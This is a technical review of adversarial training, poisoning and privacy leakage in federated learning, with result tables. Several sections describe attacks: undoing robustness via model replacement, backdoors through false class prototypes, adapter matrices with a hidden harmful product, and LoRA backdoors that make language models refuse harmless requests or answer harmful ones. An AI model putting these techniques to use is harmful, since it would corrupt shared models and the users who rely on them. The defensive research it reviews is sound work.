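Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, found that plain federated adversarial training seriously reduces clean accuracy, especially on uneven data. Their method, DBFAT, gives training examples different weights and regularizes each client's training. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that clean and robust accuracy were both low when each client held data from only one class, but improved greatly when clients contributed a small part of their data to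 a common training set. Sharing this data gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

*When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt* (Hossain, Fime and Imteaj, 2026) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Method | α = 0.05 | α = 0.3 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
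| Plain federated adversarial training | 49.1, 22.5 | 58.9, 24.3 | 79.6, 26.3 |
| CalFAT, which corrects for uneven classes | 61.0, 25.7 | 70.0, 26.8 | 74.2, 30.3 |
| FAML, their own method | 62.3, 26.5 | 70.6, 27.6 | 77.8, 32.5 |

With plain adversarial training, uneven data lowered clean accuracy by 30 points but robust accuracy, which was already low, by only four. CalFAT and FAML recovered much of the lost clean accuracy.

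FAML uses meta-learning, which trains a model that adapts quickly to new data. Each client also keeps its predictions close to the shared model's, except on examples where the shared model is wrong or has low confidence. On SVHN, robust accuracy fell from 37.5% to 35.2% when clients matched the shared model's predictions on every example, but rose to 43.2% with this exception.

FAML used only 20% of the training data, while its competitors used all of it, so even a small lead is impressive. But some of its other results look wrong. At α = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 37.4% under a one-step attack and 45.0% under BIM, which repeats that step many times and should reduce accuracy more. The other methods did worse under BIM, as expected. The AutoAttack figures are therefore a safer guide. On that test, FAML leads CalFAT by less than a point on the most uneven CIFAR-10 data and by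 nearly nine points on SVHN.

Some classes can also be rare across the whole federation. In *FedCART*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute the resulting loss of robustness to both skewed features and a poor classifier. Their clients share a feature extractor with two classifiers, and the server retrains one classifier on artificial features in which every class is equally common.

### Training different models to resist each other's attacks

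pFedDef, the defense that Kim and colleagues propose, adds adversarial training to FedEM. Every ten rounds, clients replace part of their data with adversarial examples that they make on their current models. Clients with more computing power do extra work for those with similar data. For example, suppose two such clients have 100 examples each and the target is 15% adversarial examples. If one can't make any, the other makes 30, and the shared models still learn from the intended number.

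In the CIFAR-10 results below, the outside attacker made its examples on a separately trained model. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, attack by another client | Robust accuracy, outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEM | 84 | 10 | 23 |
| Full sharing | 81 | 0 | 15 |
| Alone | 52 | 38 | 36 |
| pFedDef | 74 | 42 | 60 |
| Full sharing, adversarial training | 74 | 26 | 69 |
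| Alone, adversarial training | 46 | 30 | 31 |

When the attacker was another client, pFedDef was 16 points more robust than full sharing with adversarial training, and equally accurate on ordinary images. Against an outsider it was nine points less robust, so personalization doesn't help against every attacker. Its advantage against other clients seems to come from their not having the victim's exact model. When the clients' data were more alike, full sharing became less robust to attacks from other clients, and pFedDef was still more robust.

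The results on other datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-100, pFedDef reached only 16% robust accuracy, though full sharing with adversarial training reached just 7%. On CelebA it reached 36%, almost the same as the 35% for clients that trained alone on adversarial examples, but cooperation still raised clean accuracy there from 58% to 78%.

A careful attacker could also exploit the fact that FedEM sends every client all three shared models. An attacking client doesn't know the proportions in which a victim mixes the models, but it can look for input changes that fool all three at once. Kim and colleagues simulated this by averaging the changes computed on up to three models. The attack became more successful against plain FedEM, but pFedDef resisted it much better because all three of its models had trained on adversarial examples.

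pFedDef has a weakness during training. Robust aggregation rules don't necessarily work when clients share several models, and without them a malicious client can do great damage with scaled-up updates.

Clients can also choose whether to share what they use to make adversarial examples. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) compares personalized adversarial training with a version in which all clients jointly train one noise generator. It reports the accuracy of the worst-off client, which is useful because a good average can hide an unprotected client.

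### Filtering out fragile features

Some features of an image survive small changes, such as the outline of a truck. Others, such as faint textures, help prediction but are easy to disturb. In principle, clients could separate the two kinds and share only what they learn from the robust ones, but few methods seem to do this before uploading.

The defense by Xiong and colleagues comes closest, but it filters each client's input images rather than the parameters the client shares. It uses singular value decomposition to express each image as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. A trained mask then multiplies these strengths, so it can weaken the patterns that attackers exploit.

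For example, suppose an image has four pixels, each with the value 5, and an attacker changes them to 5.2 and 4.8 in a checkerboard. The decomposition splits the changed image into a uniform pattern of strength 10 and a checkerboard of strength 0.4. If the mask keeps the first and multiplies the second by 0.1, the pixels become 5.02 and 4.98, which removes most of the attack. The mask would also weaken a checkerboard that was in the original image, so it can remove useful detail.

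Clients train the mask and the model together on both ordinary and adversarial images. For clients with uneven data, the table gives the percent clean accuracy and then the percent robust accuracy under one of the four attacks.

| Dataset and network | No defense | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 87.0, below 1 | 86.1, 47.5 | 83.6, 52.6 |
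| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 75.6, below 1 | 74.5, 47.5 | 77.5, 56.7 |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 95.3, below 1 | 93.6, 27.6 | 94.1, 29.0 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 92.5, below 1 | 90.8, 23.5 | 92.0, 25.2 |

Adversarial training provided most of the protection, and the filter added between one and nine points. With evenly divided data, adversarial training of VGG11 on CIFAR-10 reached 81.6%, so uneven data seem to have lowered this figure by about 34 points. In the uneven setting, clients also made three passes over their data per round instead of one, which may account for part of the drop.

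These attacks are made on one client's model and used against another's, so the percentages aren't comparable with the AutoAttack results of Hossain and colleagues, where the attacker has the victim's model. An attacker that knows the mask could put its changes into the patterns the mask keeps, which would be a harder test of the filter.

### Passing robustness to clients that can't afford it

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful if a few clients with powerful hardware could do it for everyone. Hong and colleagues found that plain averaging passes on only limited robustness to the other clients. Their method, FedRBN, uses batch normalization to pass on more. Each client keeps its own means and variances, as in FedBN, but also sends them to the server.

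The method relies on the fact that adversarial images have different statistics inside a network from ordinary ones, even when they look the same. Each network therefore has two sets of means and variances, one for ordinary images and one for adversarial images. Clients that can't make adversarial examples have no way to compute the second set, so they borrow it:

1. Clients that train adversarially send the server both sets. The others send only the ordinary one.
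2. For each client without an adversarial set, the server measures how similar its ordinary statistics are to those of every client that has one.
3. It averages the adversarial statistics, giving far more weight to the most similar clients, and sends the client the result.
4. The client trains on its ordinary images twice, once with its own statistics and once with the borrowed ones, which it keeps fixed. The two losses count equally.
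5. The server averages all the other parameters as usual. At test time, clients use the adversarial set.

Suppose two powerful clients have similarities of 0.98 and 0.95 to a phone. The server divides these by 0.01 and takes exponentials, so the first client gets *e*³ ≈ 20 times the weight of the second, or about 95% of the total. If their adversarial means for some channel are 3.0 and 1.0, the phone receives a weighted average of about 2.9.

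The fourth step doubles the computation the phone needs for training, but it doesn't require computing any attacks. On handwritten and printed digits from five sources, having only 20% of clients train adversarially reduced the average computation for one pass over the data from 7.4 to 2.9 trillion operations.

The next table shows what each part of the method contributes. It gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over clients. DomainNet contains pictures in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick drawings.

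| Method | Digits, 20% of clients train adversarially | Digits, only MNIST clients do | DomainNet, 20% of clients do | DomainNet, only clients with photographs do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ordinary statistics | 41.9 | 34.6 | 22.1 | 15.4 |
| Borrowed adversarial statistics | 51.0 | 41.5 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| Borrowed statistics and extra training | 55.8 | 58.5 | 28.1 | 26.4 |
| All clients train adversarially | 62.0 | 62.0 | 35.7 | 35.7 |

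Borrowed statistics alone improved robustness on digits but slightly reduced it on DomainNet, where the image styles differ more. With the extra training, they helped in every case. The 58.5% in the second column is surprising because one source of digits gave more robustness than 20% of all clients did. In a separate experiment with less data, Hong and colleagues found that MNIST was the worst source to learn from.

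FedRBN also improved robustness to stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy on digits was 48.3%, compared with 32.9% for plain averaging, with the same clean accuracy of 84.2%. Another test compared FedRBN with having every client use a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. For about the same total computation, FedRBN's accuracy was nine points higher under attack and more than 20 points higher on ordinary images.

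FedRBN is less successful when clients hold different classes. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Hossain and colleagues at α = 0.05, its robust accuracy was 19.5% and its clean accuracy 39.4%, both lower than for plain federated adversarial training. Hong and colleagues designed it for clients whose images look different, not for clients with different classes. FedRBN beat plain adversarial training on SVHN, by 27.1% to 14.2%, but the plain model was a weak baseline. It classified about 19% of images correctly with or without most of the attacks, so it probably gave nearly every image the same label.

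Malicious clients may also be able to exploit the similarity weights. A client that sends ordinary statistics close to a victim's, along with harmful adversarial statistics, would get nearly all the weight in the victim's average. Hong and colleagues say that FedRBN can be combined with defenses against malicious clients, but they don't test this attack.

*When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt* reports that, with FAML on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarial training on just one client gave about the same robustness as adversarial training on every client, and better clean accuracy.

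### Sharing robust features but not classifiers

Sharing the extractor and keeping the head private, as in FedPer and FedRep, may also suit adversarial training if resistance to small input changes depends mostly on the extractor. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the same team's Sylva (2025), applies this idea to large pretrained image models. Clients freeze the pretrained model, train a small adapter and a classifier on adversarial examples, and upload only the adapter.

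The first experiment compared keeping the classifier private with uploading it along with the other shared parts, on three sizes of vision transformer and three datasets. Keeping it private gave better clean and robust accuracy on average. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of shared parts matters for adversarial training, because the two versions otherwise used the same training method.

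In the full system, the server also gives less weight to unusual adapters and groups similar clients, and each client stays close to the overall average and its group's average. Each client then retrains a few layers on ordinary images, choosing layers where this improves clean accuracy without losing much robustness. The table compares results for 15 clients on CIFAR-10, using PGD, a standard multi-step attack.

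| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging with TRADES, a common adversarial training loss | 50.1 | 43.4 |
| DBFAT | 53.6 | 44.9 |
| Sylva | 59.0 | 55.0 |
| Lorica | 60.8 | 57.5 |

The methods differ in so many ways that it isn't clear how much of the gain came from private classifiers. The data were also fairly evenly distributed (α = 10), although Qi and colleagues report that Lorica stayed ahead on more uneven data.

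Some of the baseline results raise doubts about the evaluation. Federated averaging with another common training method classified 39.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 42.5% of images under the PGD attack. An attack that increases the loss should not improve accuracy, so these accuracies under attack may be too high.

The tests also leave out attacks by another client, the case that matters most for partial sharing. In some tests the attacker had the victim's complete model, and in others it had only the public pretrained model. Another client would have the pretrained model and the shared adapter, but not the victim's private classifier. It remains unclear how much keeping the classifier private protects against such a client.

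### Malicious clients can undo adversarial training

A few clients may be able to remove robustness as well as spread it. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that makes the shared model vulnerable to adversarial examples again without reducing its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attack resembles a backdoor, but it has no fixed trigger, and the attacker can alter each input differently.

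To get a model that isn't robust, a small group of attacking clients first trains the robust shared model among themselves for ten rounds. In the first five rounds, half of their images are adversarial examples labelled with the model's wrong predictions. In the last five, they use only ordinary images, which restores clean accuracy. The model loses its robustness quickly, even with a single attacker. The group then uses model replacement to substitute this weakened model for the shared one.

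Kim and colleagues first gave one attacker a non-robust model and let it attack in a single round. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 42.7% to 0.4% while clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would think the model had improved.

The trimmed mean and the median both stopped this version of the attack, keeping robust accuracy at about 42%. Attackers can get past the trimmed mean by changing the model gradually. The table shows robust accuracy after 20 rounds of the gradual attack, with 40 clients in total. The last column shows results for a combined defense that uses the median for five of the network's 21 layers and the trimmed mean for the rest.

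| Attackers | Values trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean (%) | Combined defense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.0 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 20% | 12.1 | 23.7 |

In every row there were more attackers than values trimmed at each end. For example, trimming 5% of 40 clients removes two values at each end, but there were five attackers. The trimmed mean has no guarantee then, so these results don't show that it would fail with a large enough cutoff. The median did much better and failed only when more than half the clients were malicious. Kim and colleagues still prefer the trimmed mean for most layers because they say the median violates clients' privacy. But an ordinary trimmed mean also has to compare individual clients' values, so the difference in privacy seems small.

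The median has another drawback when few clients can do adversarial training. Kim and colleagues let only 15 of the 40 clients make adversarial examples, while keeping the total number about the same. Robustness fell by 20% with the median and 14% with the trimmed mean, compared with spreading the work evenly. The median probably follows the majority, which isn't training for robustness, and treats the other 15 clients as outliers. A server that uses the median to keep attackers out could therefore lose the robustness that a few clients provide.

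The combined defense applies the median to the layers where robust and ordinary models differ most. For the same input, most layers gave nearly identical outputs in the two models, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Two convolutional layers differed most, one near the start of the network and one near the end. Both belong to the extractor, so clients that keep only the head private would still expose them to attackers. Keeping those two layers private might block the attack, but clients would then have to learn much of their robustness from their own data.

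## Is it safer to share class averages or small adapters?

Instead of layers, clients can send only the average features of each class, or only an adapter, which is a small set of parameters added to a large pretrained model. Both options give a malicious client fewer numbers to manipulate, but neither is safe. A backdoor attack designed for class averages succeeded 77% to 91% of the time, and backdoors in language-model adapters succeeded up to 92% of the time when the server took a plain average. No experiment seems to have compared either option with sharing layers under the same attack, so it isn't clear which of the three is safest.

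### How FedProto works

Tan, Long and colleagues (2021), in *FedProto*, introduced a method in which clients exchange only prototypes. A prototype is the average feature vector of one class on one client. A round goes as follows:

1. Each client passes its images through its own feature extractor and averages the feature vectors of each class.
2. It sends the server one prototype for each class it has.
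3. The server averages the prototypes of each class and sends the results back.
4. Each client trains its whole model to classify its own images correctly while keeping its prototypes close to the global ones.

In the last step, client *i* minimizes

$$L_i = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j \left\|C_i^{(j)} - \bar C^{(j)}\right\|$$

where *C*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is its prototype for class *j*, *C̄*⁽ʲ⁾ is the global one, and λ sets how strongly the two attract.

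For example, suppose the features are wheels and legs. Client A has two truck photographs with features (3, 1) and (5, 1), so its truck prototype is (4, 1). Client B has six truck photographs whose features average (2, 1). If the server weights prototypes by the number of images, the global truck prototype is (2.5, 1). Client A's prototype is 1.5 away from the global one, so client A's extractor learns to give trucks a lower value for wheels. A client with only horse photographs doesn't use the truck prototype.

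In FedProto, clients keep both the extractor and the head private, so their networks can differ as long as the feature vectors have the same length. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and about three classes per client, FedProto's accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 84.4% for FedPer (which shares the extractor), 81.7% for full sharing, and 79.7% for training alone. FedProto matched FedPer even though each client sent about 2,000 numbers per round instead of 11 million. All clients started from the same pretrained network, which probably helped because their features were comparable from the start. Tan and colleagues did not test any attacks.

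### What a false class average can do

A malicious client can send any vector as its truck prototype. Suppose four clients have the same number of trucks, and the three honest ones send (3, 1). If the fourth sends (−5, 9), the average is (1, 3), which is where the horse features lie. Every client that has trucks will then pull its truck features towards its horse features, whatever network it uses.

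The client's own labels limit the damage, because its model is still trained to tell trucks from horses. The pull on the prototype is also limited if the distance in the loss isn't squared, because its strength is then λ however far away the false average is.

*PPFPL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for a version that compares prototypes by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is between −1 and 1, so a new set of global prototypes can raise a client's loss by at most 2λ, even if most clients are malicious. This guarantee is weak for λ = 1, the value in most of the paper's experiments, because a rise of 2 is almost as large as the loss from guessing among ten classes (about 2.3).

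The experiments had 20 clients with about three classes each. Malicious clients randomly altered all their training images and then computed prototypes as usual. The table shows honest clients' accuracy in percent under three ways of combining the prototypes: a plain average, an average after scaling all prototypes to the same length, and the scaled average with a filter based on cosine similarity.

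| Dataset | Malicious clients | Plain average | Same length | Same length and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 95.7 | 96.2 | 97.9 |
| MNIST | 40% | 93.1 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 86.1 | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 85.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 81.0 | 81.7 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 78.0 | 80.7 | 83.1 |

Even with a plain average, quadrupling the number of attackers lowered accuracy by at most three points, partly because clients hardly depended on each other. With 40% of clients malicious and no defense, accuracy was 78.0%, slightly below the 79.7% that clients training alone reached in Tan and colleagues' similar CIFAR-10 test. Under those conditions, cooperating therefore seems not to have improved accuracy. With the filter, clients kept most of the accuracy they gained by cooperating.

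Choosing λ involves the same trade-off as in Ditto. A larger λ slightly improved accuracy when 20% or 40% of clients were malicious, but tended to reduce it when 60% or 80% were.

*PPFPL* also compares prototype sharing with Krum on fully shared models. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, Krum reached 57.9% accuracy and prototype sharing 83.4% when clients had three classes on average. With six classes, the figures were 68.7% and 74.6%. The gap probably shrinks because a private model has less of an advantage when each client has to recognize more classes, so much of the 25-point lead may come from personalization rather than resistance to poisoning.

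### Backdoors through class averages

Corrupted training images are a mild test, since the attacker isn't choosing its prototypes to do harm. Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in *BAPFL* (a different attack from Ye and colleagues' BapFL). They first ran an ordinary backdoor attack on MNIST, which succeeded more than 80% of the time under full sharing but about 10% to 20% of the time when clients shared prototypes.

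They give two reasons. False prototypes affect only how a client's extractor trains, so they can't directly change its head. Some clients also have no images of the target class, so their heads never learn to predict it. The attack became more successful when every client received some images of that class.

Their own attack uses deliberately chosen false prototypes and triggers optimized to match the target classes. They tested it on FedProto with 20 clients and about five classes per client. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of this attack and two older ones.

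| Dataset | Malicious clients | Model replacement | Trigger split among clients | BAPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 13.3 | 38.5 | 87.1 |
| MNIST | 40% | 51.0 | 56.4 | 91.1 |
| FEMNIST | 10% | 13.7 | 11.7 | 87.4 |
| FEMNIST | 40% | 28.5 | 41.7 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 11.3 | 10.3 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 13.8 | 13.6 | 82.0 |

As with private heads, older attacks often fail, but an attack designed for the method succeeds. Clean accuracy stayed about the same on MNIST and FEMNIST and fell by a few points on CIFAR-10.

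It is harder to say how much of this success comes from poisoning. With 10% of clients malicious, adding false prototypes to the split-trigger attack raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 10.3% to 45.6%, and optimizing the triggers as well raised it to 77.4%. But four times as many attackers added less than five points, which suggests that much of the success comes from the optimized triggers. As with the optimized triggers used against private heads, some of it may not depend on poisoning. Testing the optimized triggers without false prototypes would separate the two effects, but Zeng and colleagues don't report results for this.

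### Short messages are easier to check, but only up to a point

In Tan and colleagues' MNIST network, a prototype has 50 numbers, while the whole model has 21,500. The server can compare truck prototypes with one another, limit their length, or take their median. The false prototype (−5, 9) would be easy to catch because it is more than three times as long as the honest ones and contains a negative number, which is impossible if the features come from a ReLU.

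A more careful attacker can stay within the normal range. FedPD, a prototype method with robust aggregation based on cosine similarity, was designed to resist backdoors. Zeng and colleagues' attack still succeeded against it 65% to 79% of the time on MNIST, 11 to 22 percentage points less than against FedProto.

Malicious clients can also outnumber honest ones for a particular class, even when most clients are honest. Suppose 8 of 20 clients are malicious and each honest client has half of the classes. About six honest clients then send a prototype for any given class, such as trucks, but all eight malicious clients can claim to have trucks. They would then supply 8 of about 14 truck prototypes and control the median.

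In FedProto, the server also has no model to test. Under full sharing, it can run the combined model on a few clean images to see whether accuracy has dropped. With FedProto it receives only class averages, and it can't tell whether a client computed them from real images.

### Adapters and the problem of averaging them

For large pretrained models, clients usually freeze the original parameters and train an adapter. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix **W** unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices. In the notation of *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026),

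$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{W} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$$

If **W** has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the rank is 8, then **A** is 8 × 1,000 and **B** is 1,000 × 8. **A** reduces the input to eight numbers, and **B** turns these into a change in the output. The client trains 16,000 parameters instead of a million.

If the server averages *A* and *B* separately, the product of the averages can differ from the average of the clients' weight changes. Suppose *A* and *B* are single numbers. One client has *B* = 1 and *A* = 1, so its weight change is 1. Another has *B* = 3 and *A* = 3, so its change is 9. The average change is 5, but *A* and *B* each average 2, and their product is 4.

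For two clients, the error is (*B*₁ − *B*₂)(*A*₁ − *A*₂)/4, which is 1 here. It is zero if the clients have the same *A* or the same *B*, and it can grow as their data differ more.

*Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) introduced FFA-LoRA, which removes the error by freezing **A** at its initial random values. Clients train and share only **B**. For example, if *A* is 2 on both clients and *B* is 1 on one and 3 on the other, the changes are 2 and 6, which average 4. Multiplying the average *B*, 2, by *A* also gives 4. Freezing **A** also helps when clients add random noise to protect privacy, because noise in one factor no longer multiplies noise in the other. Lorica, an adversarial-training system by Qi and colleagues, uses a similar adapter, LoRA-FA, which also freezes **A**.

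However, freezing **A** limits what the adapter can learn. For example, if a layer has two inputs and **A** = (1, 0), no choice of **B** can change how the layer responds to the second input. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that if the required change lies outside those **A** allows, training can never fully produce it. In *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), where ten clients exchanged adapters without a central server, freezing **A** lowered the average score by two to three points.

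According to *FedLoVA* (2026), FedSA-LoRA clients train both matrices but share only **A**, because **A** captures general knowledge and **B** captures what is particular to each client. The server doesn't need to produce a common weight change, so it can't get that product wrong. Each client's own change still shifts when the server replaces its **A**. In the first example, the clients' changes become 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 2 = 6 instead of 1 and 9, and the clients have to adjust **B** in the next round.

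### Which matrix would be safer to share?

Under FFA-LoRA, all clients end up with the same adapter, so it is like full sharing with fewer shared parameters. A malicious client that changes **B** changes everyone's outputs directly.

FedSA-LoRA is more like sharing an extractor and keeping the head private. If a malicious client trains one row of **A** to detect a trigger, honest clients have no reason to learn a response to it in **B**. But the attacker might make the trigger look like something honest clients already respond to, such as words of praise. Attacks of this kind have defeated private heads, so they could well defeat a private **B**. These predictions come from the image experiments, and no study seems to have tested the two designs against the same backdoor.

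Class averages and small adapters also differ in what the server can check. Dong, Xu and colleagues show in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) that a malicious client can send two adapter matrices that each look normal but have a harmful product. For example, using single numbers in place of matrices, if honest clients send the pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1), both products are 3. An attacker can send (3, 3), which contains only values that honest clients also send, but its product is 9.

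A server that receives both matrices can multiply them and check the product, but this takes more computation. FFA-LoRA avoids the problem because **A** is fixed and known, so **B** determines the product. Under FedSA-LoRA, the server never receives **B**, so it can't check the product.

### Backdoors in language-model adapters

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in three language models with about seven billion parameters each. Ten clients, up to four of them malicious, all trained LoRA adapters in each of 20 rounds. The attackers wanted the model to respond negatively, refuse harmless requests, answer harmful ones, or misjudge the sentiment of a text.

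The table gives success rates for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, in percent, averaged over five types of backdoor attack.

| Attacker's goal | Plain average, no trigger | Plain average, trigger | FLAME, trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative responses | 1 | 68 | 74 | 0 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 | 61 | 59 | 7 |
| Answering harmful requests | 44 | 47 | 46 | 7 |
| Wrong sentiment | 45 | 72 | 76 | 41 |

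The first two rows show clear backdoors. In the third, the model answered harmful requests almost as often without the trigger as with it, so the attack mainly weakened its refusals in general. An operator who didn't know the trigger could discover that by testing the model on harmful requests.

FLAME hardly helped because it looks for outliers, and here the malicious updates were more alike than the honest ones. The FedGraph defense uses this similarity. It links two clients if the cosine between their updates is above 0.8, measures each client's position in the resulting network, and groups clients with similar positions. The server ignores clients outside the main group, which has to contain more than half of all clients. FLARE, the defense for sparse updates, also relies on the similarity of malicious updates. An attacker that deliberately varied its updates might evade both defenses.

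Chen and colleagues' results don't support their claim that FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10%. With FedGraph, sentiment attacks still succeeded 41% of the time. The rate was 40% without the trigger, so the trigger had almost no effect left, and the errors probably have another cause. One of the five attacks still got the model to answer harmful requests 21% of the time.

### Does an adapter's small size limit backdoors?

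A small adapter may have too little capacity to learn a backdoor along with its main task. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compared LoRA with training all parameters, but not in federated learning. LoRA was more robust to backdoors, by up to 30% on some datasets, but less robust to untargeted poisoning.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that backdoors already in the pretrained weights succeed nearly 100% of the time under LoRA. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two are consistent if a small adapter makes it harder both to learn a backdoor and to remove one. Clients in federated learning therefore need to trust whoever supplied the frozen model, since training an adapter on clean data may not repair it.

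*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studied a malicious server instead of a malicious client. Inserting a backdoor was noticeably harder with adapters of rank 512 than with rank 1,024 or full training. Rank 512 is still large, but even the rank-32 adapter that Chen and colleagues describe for LLaMA2-7B-Chat has 16.8 million parameters, or 0.25% of the model. That leaves millions of parameters for a backdoor, so reducing the rank is unlikely to be enough by itself.

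### A runway detector with a frozen network

Adapters can also make a model robust to adversarial examples. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues trained a model to estimate an aircraft's position and orientation relative to a runway. They started with a vision transformer pretrained on road images, because lanes and runways look similar, and froze its 307 million parameters.

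Instead of using LoRA, the clients multiplied each feature *x* by a trainable scale γ and added a trainable shift β, giving γ*x* + β. For example, a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −1 change a feature of 4 to 5. Each of the five clients trained about 1.5 million scales and shifts and a prediction head on 2,800 images, then sent both to the server for averaging.

Clients also made an adversarial version of each image and trained the model to give similar features to both versions, with separate normalization for ordinary and adversarial images. The table shows the average error on adversarial images, in percent.

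| Trained and shared | Adversarial training | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | No | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| Scales, shifts and head | No | 43.9 | 48.5 |
| Whole model | Yes | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| Scales, shifts and head | Yes | 21.4 | 29.0 |

Adversarial training halved the error on synthetic images, while the choice of what to share made almost no difference. Sharing only the small part was therefore enough to preserve the robustness. The final model's error on unaltered images was already 19.5% for synthetic images and 26.3% for real ones, so the attacks added little error.

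Li and colleagues used the same attack algorithms in training and testing, so the model may do worse against an unfamiliar attack. They also didn't include malicious clients. Every client receives the same scales, shifts and head, so a malicious one could prepare adversarial images on an exact copy of the model. It could also send poisoned scales and shifts, and with five clients it would supply a fifth of every average.

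## What do the shared parts reveal, and how much bandwidth do they save?

Keeping the head private hides the part of an update that exposes labels most directly, but the shared extractor can still reveal the images. Withholding the head also saves almost no bandwidth in a typical image network, because the head is small. Sending only an adapter, class averages, or one layer at a time saves far more and tends to make images harder to reconstruct. None of these choices guarantees privacy without added noise, which can make poisoning easier.

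### How an update gives away labels and inputs

A client computes its update from private data, so a server that knows the calculation can try to work backwards from the update to the data. This is easiest to start with the head. Suppose a client takes one training step on one photograph of a dog, and the model gives probabilities of 0.2 for truck, 0.7 for horse and 0.1 for dog. The gradient for each class's bias (the constant in its score) is the class's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. The three gradients are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9, and the only negative one belongs to the correct label.

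Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, write out the gradients for a batch of *n* images. For any one class, the gradients for its bias β and its weights **w** are

$$\nabla_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i), \qquad \nabla_{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)\,\mathbf{h}_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of that class for image *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, and **h**ᵢ is the image's feature vector. A negative bias gradient proves that the batch contains the class, but the gradient can also be positive when the class is present. For example, if a batch contains one truck and one horse, and the model gives the truck a 90% chance of being a truck and the horse an 80% chance of being one, the bias gradient for trucks is (−0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.35.

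The second formula exposes the features because, with a single image, dividing a class's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives **h** exactly. The same division works for any fully connected layer with a bias, including one at the start of the extractor. If a neuron there has a bias gradient of −0.4 and weight gradients of −0.2 and −0.08, its inputs were 0.5 and 0.2. The server needs neither the label nor the head for this, so keeping the head private doesn't prevent it.

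Larger batches blend the inputs together, and convolutions don't allow such a simple division. In these cases, the server can use gradient inversion. It starts with a guessed image, computes the gradient that image would produce, and adjusts the image until its gradient matches the uploaded one. A private head should make this harder, because the server has to guess the head as well. Training for several steps before uploading also makes it harder, but *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports recovering accurate class frequencies and a significant share of images from such updates.

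### Smaller uploads usually leak less

In gradient inversion, the pixels are the unknowns and each parameter in the update supplies one equation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Go Full?* that sending fewer parameters leaks less because the server has fewer equations for the same unknowns. They tested this with an eight-layer network on CIFAR-100. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the reconstructed images in decibels. Higher values mean better reconstructions, and an increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is a tenth as large.

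| Layers in the update | Average PSNR | Highest PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.07 | 25.57 |
| First convolution only | 12.53 | 15.02 |
| Final layer only | 13.84 | 16.88 |

The best reconstruction from a full update was off by about 5% of the brightness range at a typical pixel, compared with 14% to 18% for single layers. But the full and partial updates came from models trained in different ways, so the number of layers wasn't the only difference. Clients in this method also send every layer eventually, so a server that combined several rounds would have more equations than the test allowed.

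Perifanis and Pavlidis tested sharing only the head instead of keeping it private. Clients froze the extractor and sent just the head's 12,810 parameters, out of 970,762 in the network. From one update on five sketches, the server recovered the complete set of labels, but only when one of the attack's settings was within a narrow range. It reconstructed the images poorly. Their structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.130, where 1 means identical, and they looked more like typical sketches of each class than like the client's own drawings.

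Averaging protected the labels much better. When the server had only the combined update of five or ten clients, it recovered 75.0% of the label counts, less than the 80.0% it would have got by assuming all classes were equally common.

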